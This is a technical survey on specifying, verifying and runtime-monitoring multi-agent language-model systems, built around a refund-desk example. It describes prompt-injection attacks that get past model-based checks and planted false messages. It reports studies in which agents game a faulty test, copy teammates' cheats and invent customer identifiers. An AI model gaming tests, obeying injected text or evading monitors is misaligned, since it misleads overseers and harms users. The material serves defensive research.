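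| Rule | Payer checks approvals | Payment tool checks approvals |
|---|---|---|
| R1: no payment without a matching approval | fails | holds |
| R2: only Payer can pay | holds | holds |
| R3: no channel from Intake to Payer | holds | holds |
| R4: no request is paid twice | fails | holds |
| R5: every request is eventually refused or paid | fails | fails |

R5 fails in both designs because an agent may refuse to act. Intake can receive request 17 and never forward it, and no check in the payment tool can prevent that. The shop could get a version of R5 by leaving the final step to ordinary software. For example, the web form could log each claim on arrival, and a timer could refuse any claim still unanswered after five days. The payment tool would also have to reject claims that the timer has refused. Every customer would then get an answer even if all three models stopped working, provided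 the timer keeps running. However, this version doesn't guarantee that any claim is considered, because a desk that lets every claim time out also satisfies it.

### Where a check has to sit

The two designs perform the same check in different places. A check supports a proof only if both the check and the information it uses come from components whose behaviour is known. At this desk, the tool is such a component and Payer is not. If the tool relied on a field "approved: yes" in Payer's call, the tool would perform the check but Payer would still make the decision. The tool therefore has to receive approvals from the Approver's own software.

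*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a support desk that breaks this rule because a language model checks each customer's credential. Dongol compares it with a reference desk that follows the same plan but whose model never obeys instructions hidden in untrusted text. The real desk is relatively robust if the reference desk can reproduce everything an attacker makes the real one do and reveal, with the actions and leaks occurring in the same runs.

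For this desk, Dongol proves that relative robustness holds exactly when no single input passes the check for two different valid credentials. A real credential should work for only one customer, so an input that works for two has bypassed the check. Whether such an input exists depends on the model, and nobody can prove that none does. Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack and defend accounts guarded by a language model, produced at least one such input, which made the model accept any credential. If ordinary code compared the two strings, the condition would hold by construction.

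### What has to be true of the real desk

The proofs so far concern processes on paper. They apply to a running desk under three assumptions:

- Complete mediation: every action of an agent passes through the interface where software checks the rules.
- A complete list of events: every action that matters is in the description, with the details that the rules need.
- No other channel: agents cannot affect one another or the outside world by a route that the description omits.

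*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) states such assumptions precisely for agents that test websites for security flaws. A contract specifies which targets and actions the agent may use, how much it may do and where it may send its findings. A monitor checks each proposed event and drops those that the contract excludes. The main theorem is that, for every finite sequence of proposed events, the sequence that remains satisfies the contract. The result therefore holds however the agent chooses its events, as does a proof in CSP that models the agent as CHAOS, the process that may perform any sequence of events.

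The proof is a short induction. The empty trace satisfies the contract, and each further event either is suppressed or has passed the check. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses the same induction to show that every state an adversarial model can reach is safe, again assuming complete mediation. Most of the difficulty lies in making the assumptions true. Lean has checked David and colleagues' theorem, but whoever installs the monitor must still ensure that every real action reaches it.

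Their contract language can express R4, with a budget of one payment per request number, but not R1. Past events can only use up budgets, so any event that the monitor allows late in a run would also have been allowed at the start. Under R1, however, a payment becomes possible only after an approval, so the software that reports events to the monitor would have to look up the approval and attach it to the payment.

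Complete mediation fails at the refund desk if Payer's computer stores the bank password, or if Payer can open a shell and find it. R1 can then be false even if the payment tool is flawless, because money can leave without a pay event.

The second assumption depends on the level at which software observes events. In the website example, the agent may send only GET and HEAD requests, which normally just read a page. A filter in the operating system can see which server the agent contacts, but encryption hides the type of request. The monitor must therefore run where the request is still readable, such as in the tool that sends it. The refund desk has a similar gap. The event pay(*r*, *a*) does not include the recipient, so if Payer fills in the account number, 40 approved euros can go to the wrong person without breaking any of the five rules.

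A hidden channel to the bank can make R1, R2 and R4 fail, but these rules still hold if the channel only connects the agents. If Intake and Payer secretly share a memory and plan together, for example, any sequence of visible events they produce is still one that two CHAOS processes could produce, and the tool blocks the same payments as before. However, R3 is then false of the real desk, although it is true of the description.

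*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents. Its machine-checked theorems apply to the interpreter that calls the model, which narrows the gap between description and running code. Every agent written in the language has a guarantee about where information may flow, provided that the tools and computers around the interpreter behave as the theorems assume.

### True statements that nobody can prove

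Statements about the agents' competence cannot be proved without assumptions about the agents, even when the statements are true. Suppose Checker's model would attach the right policy passage to every report. When CHAOS replaces the model, the desk has a trace in which the first report contains the wrong passage, so the check fails. R1 had the same problem until the payment tool took over comparing the two numbers. No comparable program can decide which passage is relevant, which is presumably why the shop uses a model for that task.

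It also cannot be proved that Intake reads the right amount from a customer's message, and the same is true of most of what would make the desk useful. Statements about service cannot be proved either. David and colleagues exclude liveness from their theorems, and Dongol excludes availability.

A designer can recover some of the loss without trusting the model, by describing the software around it. If code copies the claim's number and amount into Intake's message, the right description is CHAOS in parallel with a process that does the copying, and this has far fewer traces than CHAOS alone. ZipperGen, the language of Bollig and colleagues, goes further by having its projected programs handle all the messages, so its freedom from deadlock doesn't depend on which values of the right type the model returns.

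Theorems that hold "for every model" can cover different ranges of behaviour. In Dongol's theorems about agents, the attacker chooses which text the model obeys and when. Otherwise, the agent follows a plan fixed before it reads anything untrusted, and in most of the designs an obeyed instruction triggers one tool call. A theorem that uses CHAOS assumes less about the agent, because CHAOS follows no plan.

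### Assuming that the agent does its part

A designer can instead assume something about the agent and prove what follows. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the designer first proves that the rest of the system has a property *G* if the agent satisfies an assumption *E*. A separate proof then shows that the agent satisfies *E*, and together the two proofs establish *G*. In CSP, the assumption is a process, such as PAYER, and the real agent satisfies it by refining that process. CHAOS is the weakest such assumption, and an agent satisfies it by keeping to its alphabet.

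*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) applies this division to an agent and its monitor. One proof shows that the agent departs from a safe reference only by making certain injected requests, and only after untrusted text has entered its context. A separate proof shows that the monitor denies these requests. The only condition linking the two proofs is that the monitor is in deny mode whenever the agent has read untrusted text. The same proof about the monitor holds for every plan the agent might follow.

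Two agents' assumptions can depend on each other. Each may promise to obey a safety rule as long as the other has obeyed its own so far. Relying on both promises is sound if both rules hold at the start, because neither agent can be the first to break its rule. The same reasoning fails for liveness. Under the two precautions that deadlocked the desk, Checker and Payer could each promise to act if the other eventually does, and both would keep their promises by never acting.

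There is usually no proof that a learned policy satisfies the assumption. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the assumption explicit. A language model annotates each step of a workflow with preconditions, which must hold before the step, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish everything that later steps need. This check assumes that if a step's preconditions hold, running the step can produce a result that meets its postconditions. Wang and colleagues call this LLMExec, describe it as a modelling assumption and do not measure it at this stage.

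The word "can" makes the assumption weak. A model that answered at random would often satisfy it, since a random answer can be right. Chaining such steps together shows at most that a successful run is possible, whereas R1 has to hold in every run. Replacing "can" with "will" would make R1 easy to prove at the refund desk, because Payer's step could have the postcondition "the amount paid equals the amount approved", but the proof would then assume what the shop wanted to find out.

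Such a proof still helps find faults in the design, because a workflow that fails even with ideal agents needs repair whichever model runs it. In one of the paper's examples, a step that verifies a software fix needs evidence from an earlier step, but the workflow runs each step without the earlier conversation, so even a perfect model wouldn't have that evidence.

Wang and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice, using five models on 50 hard software bugs and 100 questions about AI papers. For each task, they compared three workflows that passed verification with three that failed.

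| Task | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Software bugs solved | 58.3% | 43.5% |
| Questions answered correctly | 36.6% | 27.5% |

Each group had only three workflows, so other differences between the workflows may explain part of the gap. The repairs are better evidence. When the researchers corrected the fault that Lean had found in one failing workflow, the share of bugs solved rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5.

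Even so, the workflows that passed left about 42% of the bugs unsolved. In each of those runs, either a step failed to meet its postconditions or meeting them all was not enough to solve the bug. If each of a workflow's ten steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed in only about 60% of runs.

Lean4Agent therefore also examines finished runs to find the step that broke its conditions. In the workflows tested, programs could check 1,302 of the 1,460 conditions, and the other 158 needed a language model to judge them. In one run, on a bug in the web framework Django, the step at fault was the verification step, which accepted the fix while tests were still failing. Ordinary software could report the test results, so the workflow could have required that software to report a pass before continuing.

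## What happens when the specification is enforced on running agents?

A program that holds up a workflow until the tests pass is a simple monitor. A monitor can also apply a rule such as R1 to what the agents do. But some rules can't be enforced by any monitor, and blocking a wrong step doesn't by itself lead an agent to the right one.

### Security automata

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider models a monitor as a security automaton. The automaton has a set of states, one or more starting states, a set of input symbols, and a function that gives the possible next states for each state and symbol. At the refund desk, the symbols are the events. Before each event, the monitor checks whether the current state has a transition labeled with that event. If it does, the event goes ahead and the automaton changes state; otherwise, the monitor stops the system.

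For a single claim *c* = (*r*, *a*), the automaton for R1 has two states:

```
            any event except
         approve(c) and pay(c)                 any event
                ┌──────┐                        ┌──────┐
                │      ▼                        │      ▼
 start ──►  [ NOT APPROVED ] ──approve(c)──► [  APPROVED  ]
```

No arrow labelled pay(*c*) leaves the state on the left, so the monitor stops any payment that comes before the approval. The CSP process R1(*c*) expresses the same condition. FDR checks every run of a model against that process, whereas the monitor checks one real run.

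The automaton can cover all claims at once by storing a set of approved claims instead of having a separate state for each combination. A run passes two monitors together exactly when it passes each one alone, so the shop can write R1 and R4 separately. The payment tool TOOL(*S*, *D*) described earlier combines the two.

A monitor that can only stop a system enforces only safety properties, because it observes only the current run, up to the present. If a run has broken a rule but a later event could still satisfy it, the monitor must reject the run immediately, because the system might halt before that event. The monitor must also reject every bad run after finitely many events, or it would never act. Every rejected run therefore has a finite beginning after which the monitor accepts no continuation, which defines a safety property. A monitor for R5 would have to stop the desk as soon as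 the first claim arrived, because the claim would not yet have an answer.

The monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. It can't enforce a deadline such as "an answer within five working days", because time keeps passing after it stops the desk. Schneider gives a similar example, a limit in seconds on how long a user may wait for a resource. The monitor could enforce a limit in execution steps, because it can prevent further steps.

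Besides complete mediation, Schneider requires that the monitored program be unable to alter the monitor or its records. A monitor around a language model usually refuses a single call and returns an error message, so that the agent can try something else. Schneider notes that allowing this response does not let a monitor enforce more rules.

### Monitors that hold events back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study a stronger monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress events the system attempts and insert events of its own. They require it to be sound, meaning every run it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning a run that already obeys the rule is output unchanged. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor that blocked everything would count as enforcing R1 to R4.

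An edit automaton can enforce some liveness properties by holding events back. For example, to enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, the automaton suppresses the payment, waits for the confirmation and then releases both. This works for any computable renewal property that the empty run obeys. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite prefixes do.

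Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the same payment rule to show why less can be enforced on agents. Many tool calls are irreversible, so a gate in front of them has to decide at once. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, but blocking the payment disrupts runs in which the confirmation would have come. Ray proves that such gates can enforce only safety properties, even if they can substitute a different call. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting for example that a monitor cannot hold back an email while it waits for the reply.

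Even an edit automaton cannot enforce R5 when claims keep overlapping. Consider the run receive 1, receive 2, refuse 1, receive 3, refuse 2, receive 4, refuse 3, and so on. Every claim gets an answer, but at least one claim is always open after the start. No beginning of the run except the empty one satisfies R5, so an automaton that waited until every claim received so far had an answer would hold everything back forever. Ligatti and colleagues give the same argument for a rule that every opened resource must eventually be closed. The timer described earlier avoids this by issuing a refusal itself on the fifth day. It enforces a deadline instead of R5, so it refuses some claims that the Approver would have granted on the sixth.

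### Offering only the permitted tools

A monitor normally acts after the model has chosen a tool call. *Concordat*, a Python library by Milad Sikaroudi that borrows from session types, acts earlier by giving the model, on each turn, only the tools allowed in the current state of a protocol.

The protocol is a tuple (*S*, *A*, *s*₀, *F*, δ) of states, actions, a starting state, final states and a function δ that gives the possible next states for each permitted action. The developer writes an agent as a class whose methods are tools, and marks each method with the state in which it is legal and the states to which it leads. The paper's example happens to be a refund agent:

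| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | verify_identity | verified or denied |
| verified | propose_refund | awaiting approval |
| awaiting approval | approve_refund (a human decides) | refunded or denied |

When the developer defines the class, *Concordat* checks five conditions:

- There is at least one final state.
- Final states allow no further actions.
- Every permitted action leads to at least one state.
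- Every state is reachable from the start.
- Every state has a path to a final state.

The last condition excludes dead ends, such as an approved claim for 600 euros that Payer isn't permitted to pay. It guarantees that the agent can finish, but not that it will. The actions are tool names without arguments, so the protocol also can't require the refunded amount to equal the approved amount. The code inside the tools would have to check that.

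If the model calls a tool it was not offered, the library returns an error before any of the tool's code runs. The library also turns off parallel calls, so each call starts from the state left by the one before. In the first live run, the model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that produced it had disappeared from the list. Sikaroudi then added a sentence to the prompt explaining that tools appear step by step.

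Teams often extend an existing agent, and a careless extension could bypass that agent's protocol. *Concordat* therefore compares the new agent's protocol with that of the original, or parent, agent. If the actions added by the extension are removed from any run of the new agent, the remaining sequence must be one that the parent allows. Whenever the new agent enters one of the parent's states, the parent must also be able to reach that state at that point. The new agent's final states must be among the parent's, and a human must still decide every step that a human decides in the parent.

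The library checks the runs by searching pairs (*q*, *K*), where *q* is a state of the new agent and *K* is the set of states the parent could be in. If a developer adds a tool instant_refund that leads straight from "start" to "refunded", the search reaches "refunded" while *K* is still {start}, and the library rejects the class. Like trace refinement in CSP, this check only rules out bad runs, so an agent that can only deny refunds would pass.

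### The test with impatient customers

Sikaroudi tested the library on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent changes bookings in a database. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change. The protocol for this test had two states, "chatting" and "confirmed", and the agent could use the tools that change the database only in "confirmed". A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" switched the protocol to "confirmed", and any other customer message returned it to "chatting".

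The standard agent, running on Claude Haiku 5.5, never broke the rule when customers were cooperative. Sikaroudi then instructed the simulated customers to push back the first time the agent asked them to confirm a change, for example by saying "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again.

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
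| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | *Concordat* | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | *Concordat* | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the gate and the measurement use the same keyword test for a "yes", which is a crude sign of consent. The informative results are how often the standard agent broke the rule and how little task success changed. Sikaroudi read the messages before 49 of the standard agent's flagged changes. In 47 cases the customer had plainly not agreed, and in the other two the customer had said "go ahead".

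In the first Haiku run under pressure, which Sikaroudi examined, the benchmark missed violations in 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change. It gave those 8 full reward because the database ended in the expected state. A shop that judged its refund desk only by final balances would likewise miss violations of R1 whenever the Approver would have agreed anyway.

Withholding tools accounted for nearly all of the effect. In that same run, the model attempted a forbidden change only once. The differences in task success are small enough that they could be due to chance, but the failures have a clear pattern. In 13 of the Haiku runs, the standard agent passed and the *Concordat* agent failed, and in 11 of these the *Concordat* agent gave up and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi therefore added instructions to restate the change and ask again. In the gpt-4.1 test that followed,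 the *Concordat* agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent transferred 11. Because the model changed along with the prompt, the test doesn't show how much the new instructions helped.

### Decisions on partial information

The airline agent works alone, so its monitor has the whole history in one place. In a system with several agents, a decision can use only the events reported in messages so far. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) extends ZipperGen with conditions about those events.

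In Bollig's example, an agent called Committer may merge a change to a program only if the tests have passed. TestRunner reports a pass and then a failure, but the failure report is still in transit when Committer decides. A monitor with a log of the whole system would block the merge, but Committer's own condition allows it because the latest test result Committer has received is the pass.

An event *f* is visible from an event *e* if a chain of local steps and messages leads from *f* to *e*. The logic's main operator, @B(φ), evaluates the condition φ at the latest visible event of agent B. Committer's condition on the tests includes

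@TestRunner((*status* ≠ failed ∧ *status* ≠ pending) S *status* = passed),

where S means "since". The formula requires a pass, with neither a failure nor a new round of testing after it. A second condition checks that the result concerns the version that Committer is about to merge.

To evaluate such formulas, each agent keeps a vector clock, a list of how many of each agent's events are visible to it. Each message carries the sender's clock and its current values for the parts of the formulas. The receiver compares the clocks and copies the sender's values for each agent about which the sender has newer information. Bollig proves, with a check in Lean, that the value computed this way always equals the formula's defined value at that event. Evaluating the code-review condition takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and adds 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a test with a different formula,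 the added data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32.

These conditions suit some of the desk's rules better than others. R1 requires a past approval, and once Payer has received notice of one, no later message can undo that fact. R4 depends on there being no earlier payment. If two Payers work in parallel, each may see no payment for claim 17, and both then pay it. The same problem arises when a mandate has been withdrawn but the notice has not yet arrived. For such rules, a single component, such as the payment tool, has to put the events in order.

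Information can also go out of date while a model is writing its answer. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes a booking agent that reads a travel date, spends several seconds drafting a reservation and submits the old date after the user has changed it. One remedy locks the record while the model works. Another checks just before the write whether the data has changed, and discards the answer if so. Khan verified both by machine. Locking used up to 2.3 times as many tokens, while checking before the write added about 8% on one workload and showed no clear increase on the others.

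### Looking ahead with a CSP model

Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, use a CSP model of a system twice. First they check each event against it. If the event fits, they examine every continuation that the model still allows and ask whether a chosen property holds in them. The monitor returns one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| rejected | the run has left the model |
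| true | every remaining continuation satisfies the property |
| false | no remaining continuation satisfies it |
| inconclusive | some do and some do not |

A monitor can refute a liveness property from a finite trace only if it also has a model of the system. Suppose the refund desk uses the Payer that stops at claims over 500 euros. After approve(1, 600), no continuation in the model contains a payment or a refusal of claim 1, so the monitor can report at once that R5 will fail.

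Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear waste store and must turn back if it finds high radiation. After such a reading, the monitor reported that the mission could no longer be completed, and the rover aborted it two events later. On a normal run, the monitor determined eight events before the end that the rover would visit every waypoint. Monitoring took 1.84 milliseconds per event. On artificial, densely connected models, the time per event rose from about 0.3 milliseconds with 10 states to about 700 milliseconds with 200 states, after more than six minutes of preparation. The refund desk with ten requests had 24,024 states even after abstraction, so monitoring it would probably require a faster implementation.

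The quality of the predictions depends on the model. The rover's designers know what it should do after each reading. But if a model lets each agent do anything in its alphabet, it excludes hardly any futures, and for a rule like R5 the verdict stays inconclusive until the answer arrives. *Predictive Varanus* also only reports verdicts and does not yet use negative ones to intervene, which it leaves to future work.

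### Does blocking a step make the task succeed?

When a monitor blocks a call, the agent's later proposals change. Ray points out that recorded runs without a monitor therefore can't be used to determine how often the same agent would succeed with one. Measuring that success rate requires testing the complete system.

Dantas and colleagues report that in one test of enforcement, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. They give this claim their lowest grade of certainty, and nobody has replicated the study.

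The original is *The Verifier Tax* (2026), by Sah, Sah and colleagues. They ran two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's airline tasks and on 115 retail tasks, for 2,970 runs in all. A verifier, which was the same model with a different prompt, examined each proposed action and could send it back with a criticism. The table compares agents without a verifier to agents whose verifier had the shop's or airline's policy in its prompt.

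| Model and tasks | No verifier: completed | No verifier: completed safely | Verifier: completed | Verifier: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was close to zero even without blocking, so blocking did not cause the low figures. Safe completion was slightly higher with the verifier in three of the four rows. The 94% is a share of proposed actions, not tasks, and comes from one model on the retail tasks. Nearly every retail task that model completed under the verifier still contained a violation, so the 94% probably leaves out violations the verifier didn't detect.

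Most of those violations were invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool found a matching account, the agent completed the task, and the benchmark gave it full reward. A verifier that only reads text can easily miss this, since an invented name looks like a real one.

Sah and colleagues stress that agents rarely recovered after a rejection, with success rates of about 6 to 26%, but these models rarely succeeded without one either. Among runs with a verifier, 21.3% of those without any rejection or tool error succeeded, compared with 18.7% of those with rejections but no tool errors. The verifier's clearest effect was to raise token use to 2.0 to 2.8 times the original.

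Exact checks did better in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), which placed four short programs in front of the airline tools. Each program checked a proposed change against the database and one policy rule. With gpt-4o-mini, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. Success rose because a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in a wrong state, so blocking it gives the agent another chance. On the tasks where a check blocked a change, two thirds of the runs still failed.

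Nearly all the improvement came from the check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another check was right only 5% of the time. On retail tasks, where the tools already enforce their own rules, the checks added little. If a check crashes, the call goes through, which avoids false alarms but would be a poor choice for R1.

*Concordat*'s result differs from that of Sah and colleagues for several reasons. It counted violations of a single rule, while Sah and colleagues counted any of three kinds of violation, so an invented identifier would not have appeared in *Concordat*'s figures. Its gate also applied an exact test, not a model's judgement. Its models were stronger too, with Haiku passing 87.5% of its runs before any enforcement. Probably most important, the agent could comply just by asking again, and the simulated customer then always said yes. An agent that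 needs an identifier the customer won't give has no such option.

Two recent designs address these weaknesses. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) accepts facts only from actual tool results and the user's messages, not from the model's own statements, so it could refuse the lookup of John Doe. *Soteria* (2026) combines a monitor with a plan that software has verified in advance, to give a blocked agent a concrete way to continue. At the refund desk, a refused payment could come back to Payer with the reason "no approval for 400 euros; request 17 is approved for 40".

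## Which failures can such a specification not express?

A payment tool that enforces R1 exactly will still pay 50 euros to a customer who asked for 20 if Intake recorded 50. That run breaks no rule, so a monitor will not block it. Similar failures arise when permitted messages mislead the agent that reads them, when they carry information they should not, and when an agent does something that the specification leaves out.

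### What the messages mean

Suppose a customer writes, "I paid 50 euros for the kettle and would like 20 back for the broken lid." Intake's model picks the wrong number, and the trace is

receive(17, 50), forward(17, 50), report(17, 50), approve(17, 50), pay(17, 50).

All five rules hold. The desk would produce the same trace for a customer who had really asked for 50 euros, so a specification must permit both runs or forbid both.

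The designer could add the customer's text to the receive event, and the two traces would then differ. But the rule would also need a function that gives the right amount for every possible text, and nobody can write one.

The same problem occurs wherever software turns words into an event. For example, the gate in *Concordat*'s airline test treated any customer message containing "yes" as consent. At the refund desk, the same check would turn the Approver's reply "yes, but not that one" into approve(17, 40). The Payer would then pay a claim that the Approver had meant to reject, even though the events occurred in the correct order.

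In the 1990s, designers of agent languages tried to include the meaning of messages in the specification. Messages had types such as "inform" and "request", and the best-known standard, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), defined these types by the sender's state of mind. Roughly, an agent could inform another agent of a statement only if the sender believed it and did not think the receiver already believed it.

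Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected that such definitions don't suit independent agents from different builders, because there is no uniform way to determine their beliefs and intentions. Under the FIPA definition, Checker's report would be a proper "inform" only if Checker believed that the policy applied. The objection is stronger for language models, because there is no agreed way to determine what the model behind Checker believes, and asking it only produces another message.

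Singh's alternative defines messages by the social commitments they create, and states these in temporal logic, a notation for claims about the order of events. A commitment is public, so anyone with the record of events can check whether its holder has met it. At the refund desk, the commitments could be these:

| Event | Commitment that begins | Commitment that ends |
|---|---|---|
| receive(*r*, *a*) | the shop owes the customer an answer | |
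| approve(*r*, *a*) | the shop owes the customer *a* euros | the answer |
| refuse(*r*, *a*) | the shop owes the customer a reason | the answer |
| pay(*r*, *a*) | | the debt of *a* euros |

Unlike the five rules, this obliges the shop to explain a refusal. But the run with the kettle still complies with the specification, because the shop takes on a debt of 50 euros and pays it. Commitments specify how a message changes what the parties owe each other, but they do not determine whether the amount in the message is the one the customer had in mind.

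In their lecture slides *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh (2012) add that a small, fixed set of message types is rarely adequate, and that developers add further layers of meaning without documenting them. Chopra and Singh recommend creating types for the application, such as "approve" at the refund desk, and using commitments to define them. Current agent protocols have mostly moved away from such formal definitions. Yuan and colleagues recount that the older languages depended on handcrafted vocabularies that were often too rigid for open-ended settings, and that the newer protocols gave up much of the formal meaning to make integration easier.

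The best remedy is probably a structured confirmation. Before Intake forwards a claim, ordinary software shows the customer "Refund of 50 euros for request 17" with buttons to confirm or decline. Pressing the confirm button creates the event confirm(17, 50), and a new rule requires each forward(*r*, *a*) to come after a confirm(*r*, *a*) from the customer. This exposes the error with the kettle if the customer is honest enough to decline an extra 30 euros. By convention, pressing the button counts as confirmation even if the customer hasn't read the text, much as a bid at an auction binds the bidder regardless of intent.

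This adds a step to every claim, including the many that Intake read correctly. The form also has no button for "20 euros, or a new lid if you have one". The shop put a language model at Intake to interpret such sentences, and each narrower message type loses part of that interpretation.

### Influence through permitted channels

Suppose request 17 arrives after the return period ends. The customer falsely writes that a colleague has already extended the deadline, and Intake copies the sentence into the request's notes. Checker's model treats the statement as true and reports that the claim is in time. The Approver approves the claim based on the report, and Payer pays it. Every message used a declared channel and R1 to R5 hold, but the shop has paid a claim that its policy excludes.

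A declared channel lets one agent write to another, but it doesn't determine how much the outcome depends on those messages. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in a five-agent system much like the refund desk. The agents decide on refunds, exchanges and warranty repairs, and each sees only the records its role requires. The researchers replaced the messages on one channel at a time with plausible but false ones, then counted how often a correct decision became wrong. The most damaging fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks.

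A designer would like to identify those channels in advance. MESA ranks channels by averaging eight measures. Six, such as how many shortest paths use the channel, come from the declared graph. The other two come from ordinary test runs and record how far accuracy falls when the researchers remove the channel or replace its messages with filler. The table shows what share of the successful attacks entered through the chosen channels.

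| How the channels were chosen | Top 10% of channels | Top 20% of channels |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| from the graph alone | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| from the graph and test runs | 33.9% | 42.9% |

The graph alone was hardly better than chance. The study used only 20 customer-service tasks and, for this ranking, three small open models, so the exact figures may not hold for other tasks or models. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a list of channels is a poor guide to which ones matter.

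This kind of influence can occur without an attacker. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads among agents that can read one another's work. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

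Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. The software labelled each submission "accepted" if its code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The effect varied between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

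Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations. The label "accepted" may act as permission, which fits the finding that agents copied the same code less often under other labels. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why a cheat still spreads after it is rejected.

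Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Only the first cheater was planted, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments with labels. None of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem cheated, so the task also mattered.

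None of these runs would have violated a specification of roles, permissions and channels, because the agents read a record they were allowed to read and submitted code they were allowed to submit. The automated check accepted code that cheated to pass the tests and rejected every correct solution. A refund desk with several Checkers that read one another's accepted reports would have the same kind of channel. However, Vaid tested only programming, and a careless reading of the refund policy may spread less easily.

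One remedy is to inspect message content. Li and colleagues placed a detector on the top fifth of the channels in MESA's ranking, where it replaced a message with a neutral placeholder if the receiver's other evidence did not support it. This prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% on randomly chosen channels, and lowered accuracy on tasks without an attack by about 4 points. With the detector on every channel, prevention rose only to 34.0%, so about two thirds of attacks still succeeded, while accuracy fell from 93.3% to 90.9%.

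Another remedy is to isolate agents so that they cannot copy a cheat from one another's work, but this also stops them from learning from honest work. Having fewer channels can also make a system easier to mislead. In MESA's customer-service tests, false messages succeeded about 35% of the time when the agents formed a chain and about 10% when every agent could write to every other, because a receiver with several sources can notice a contradiction. Extra channels probably helped there because the other messages contained the truth. In Vaid's experiments, extra channels also brought agents the only code that passed.

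Vaid recommends keeping the shared record but labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Warnings also help if they come before a cheat is labelled as accepted. When an honest agent named the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record already labelled it as accepted. For the refund desk, this suggests checking a sample of Checker's reports against the policy before other agents can read them. The shop would have to pay for those checks, and every sampled report would arrive later.

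### What the messages reveal

Suppose the customer who made request 17 mentions in confidence that they are in hospital. Payer's model reads the remark and writes "Refund 17, get well soon" in the reference line of the bank transfer. The amount is right and the approval is valid, but the bank now has a hint about the customer's health. The shop wants such remarks to have no effect on what the bank sees.

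Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, call this requirement noninterference. Let *w* be a sequence of inputs, each consisting of a user and a command. Let ⟦*w*⟧ᵤ be what user *u* sees after *w*, and let *p_A*(*w*) be the same sequence without the commands in a set *A*. The commands in *A* do not interfere with *u* if, for every sequence *w*,

⟦*w*⟧ᵤ = ⟦*p_A*(*w*)⟧ᵤ.

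In the example, *A* contains the private remarks and *u* is the bank. Deleting all the remarks from the input must not change what the bank sees.

No rule about single traces can express the requirement that a desk's messages not reveal whether a customer is ill. For example, one desk might write the reference line "Refund" if the customer is well and "Refund, with best wishes" if the customer is ill. A second desk might choose between the same two lines by tossing a coin, so its choice reveals nothing. Every trace of the first desk is also a possible trace of the second, so the first desk obeys every rule about single traces that the second one obeys. Detecting the leak requires comparing runs. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties, because they concern the whole set of a system's traces.

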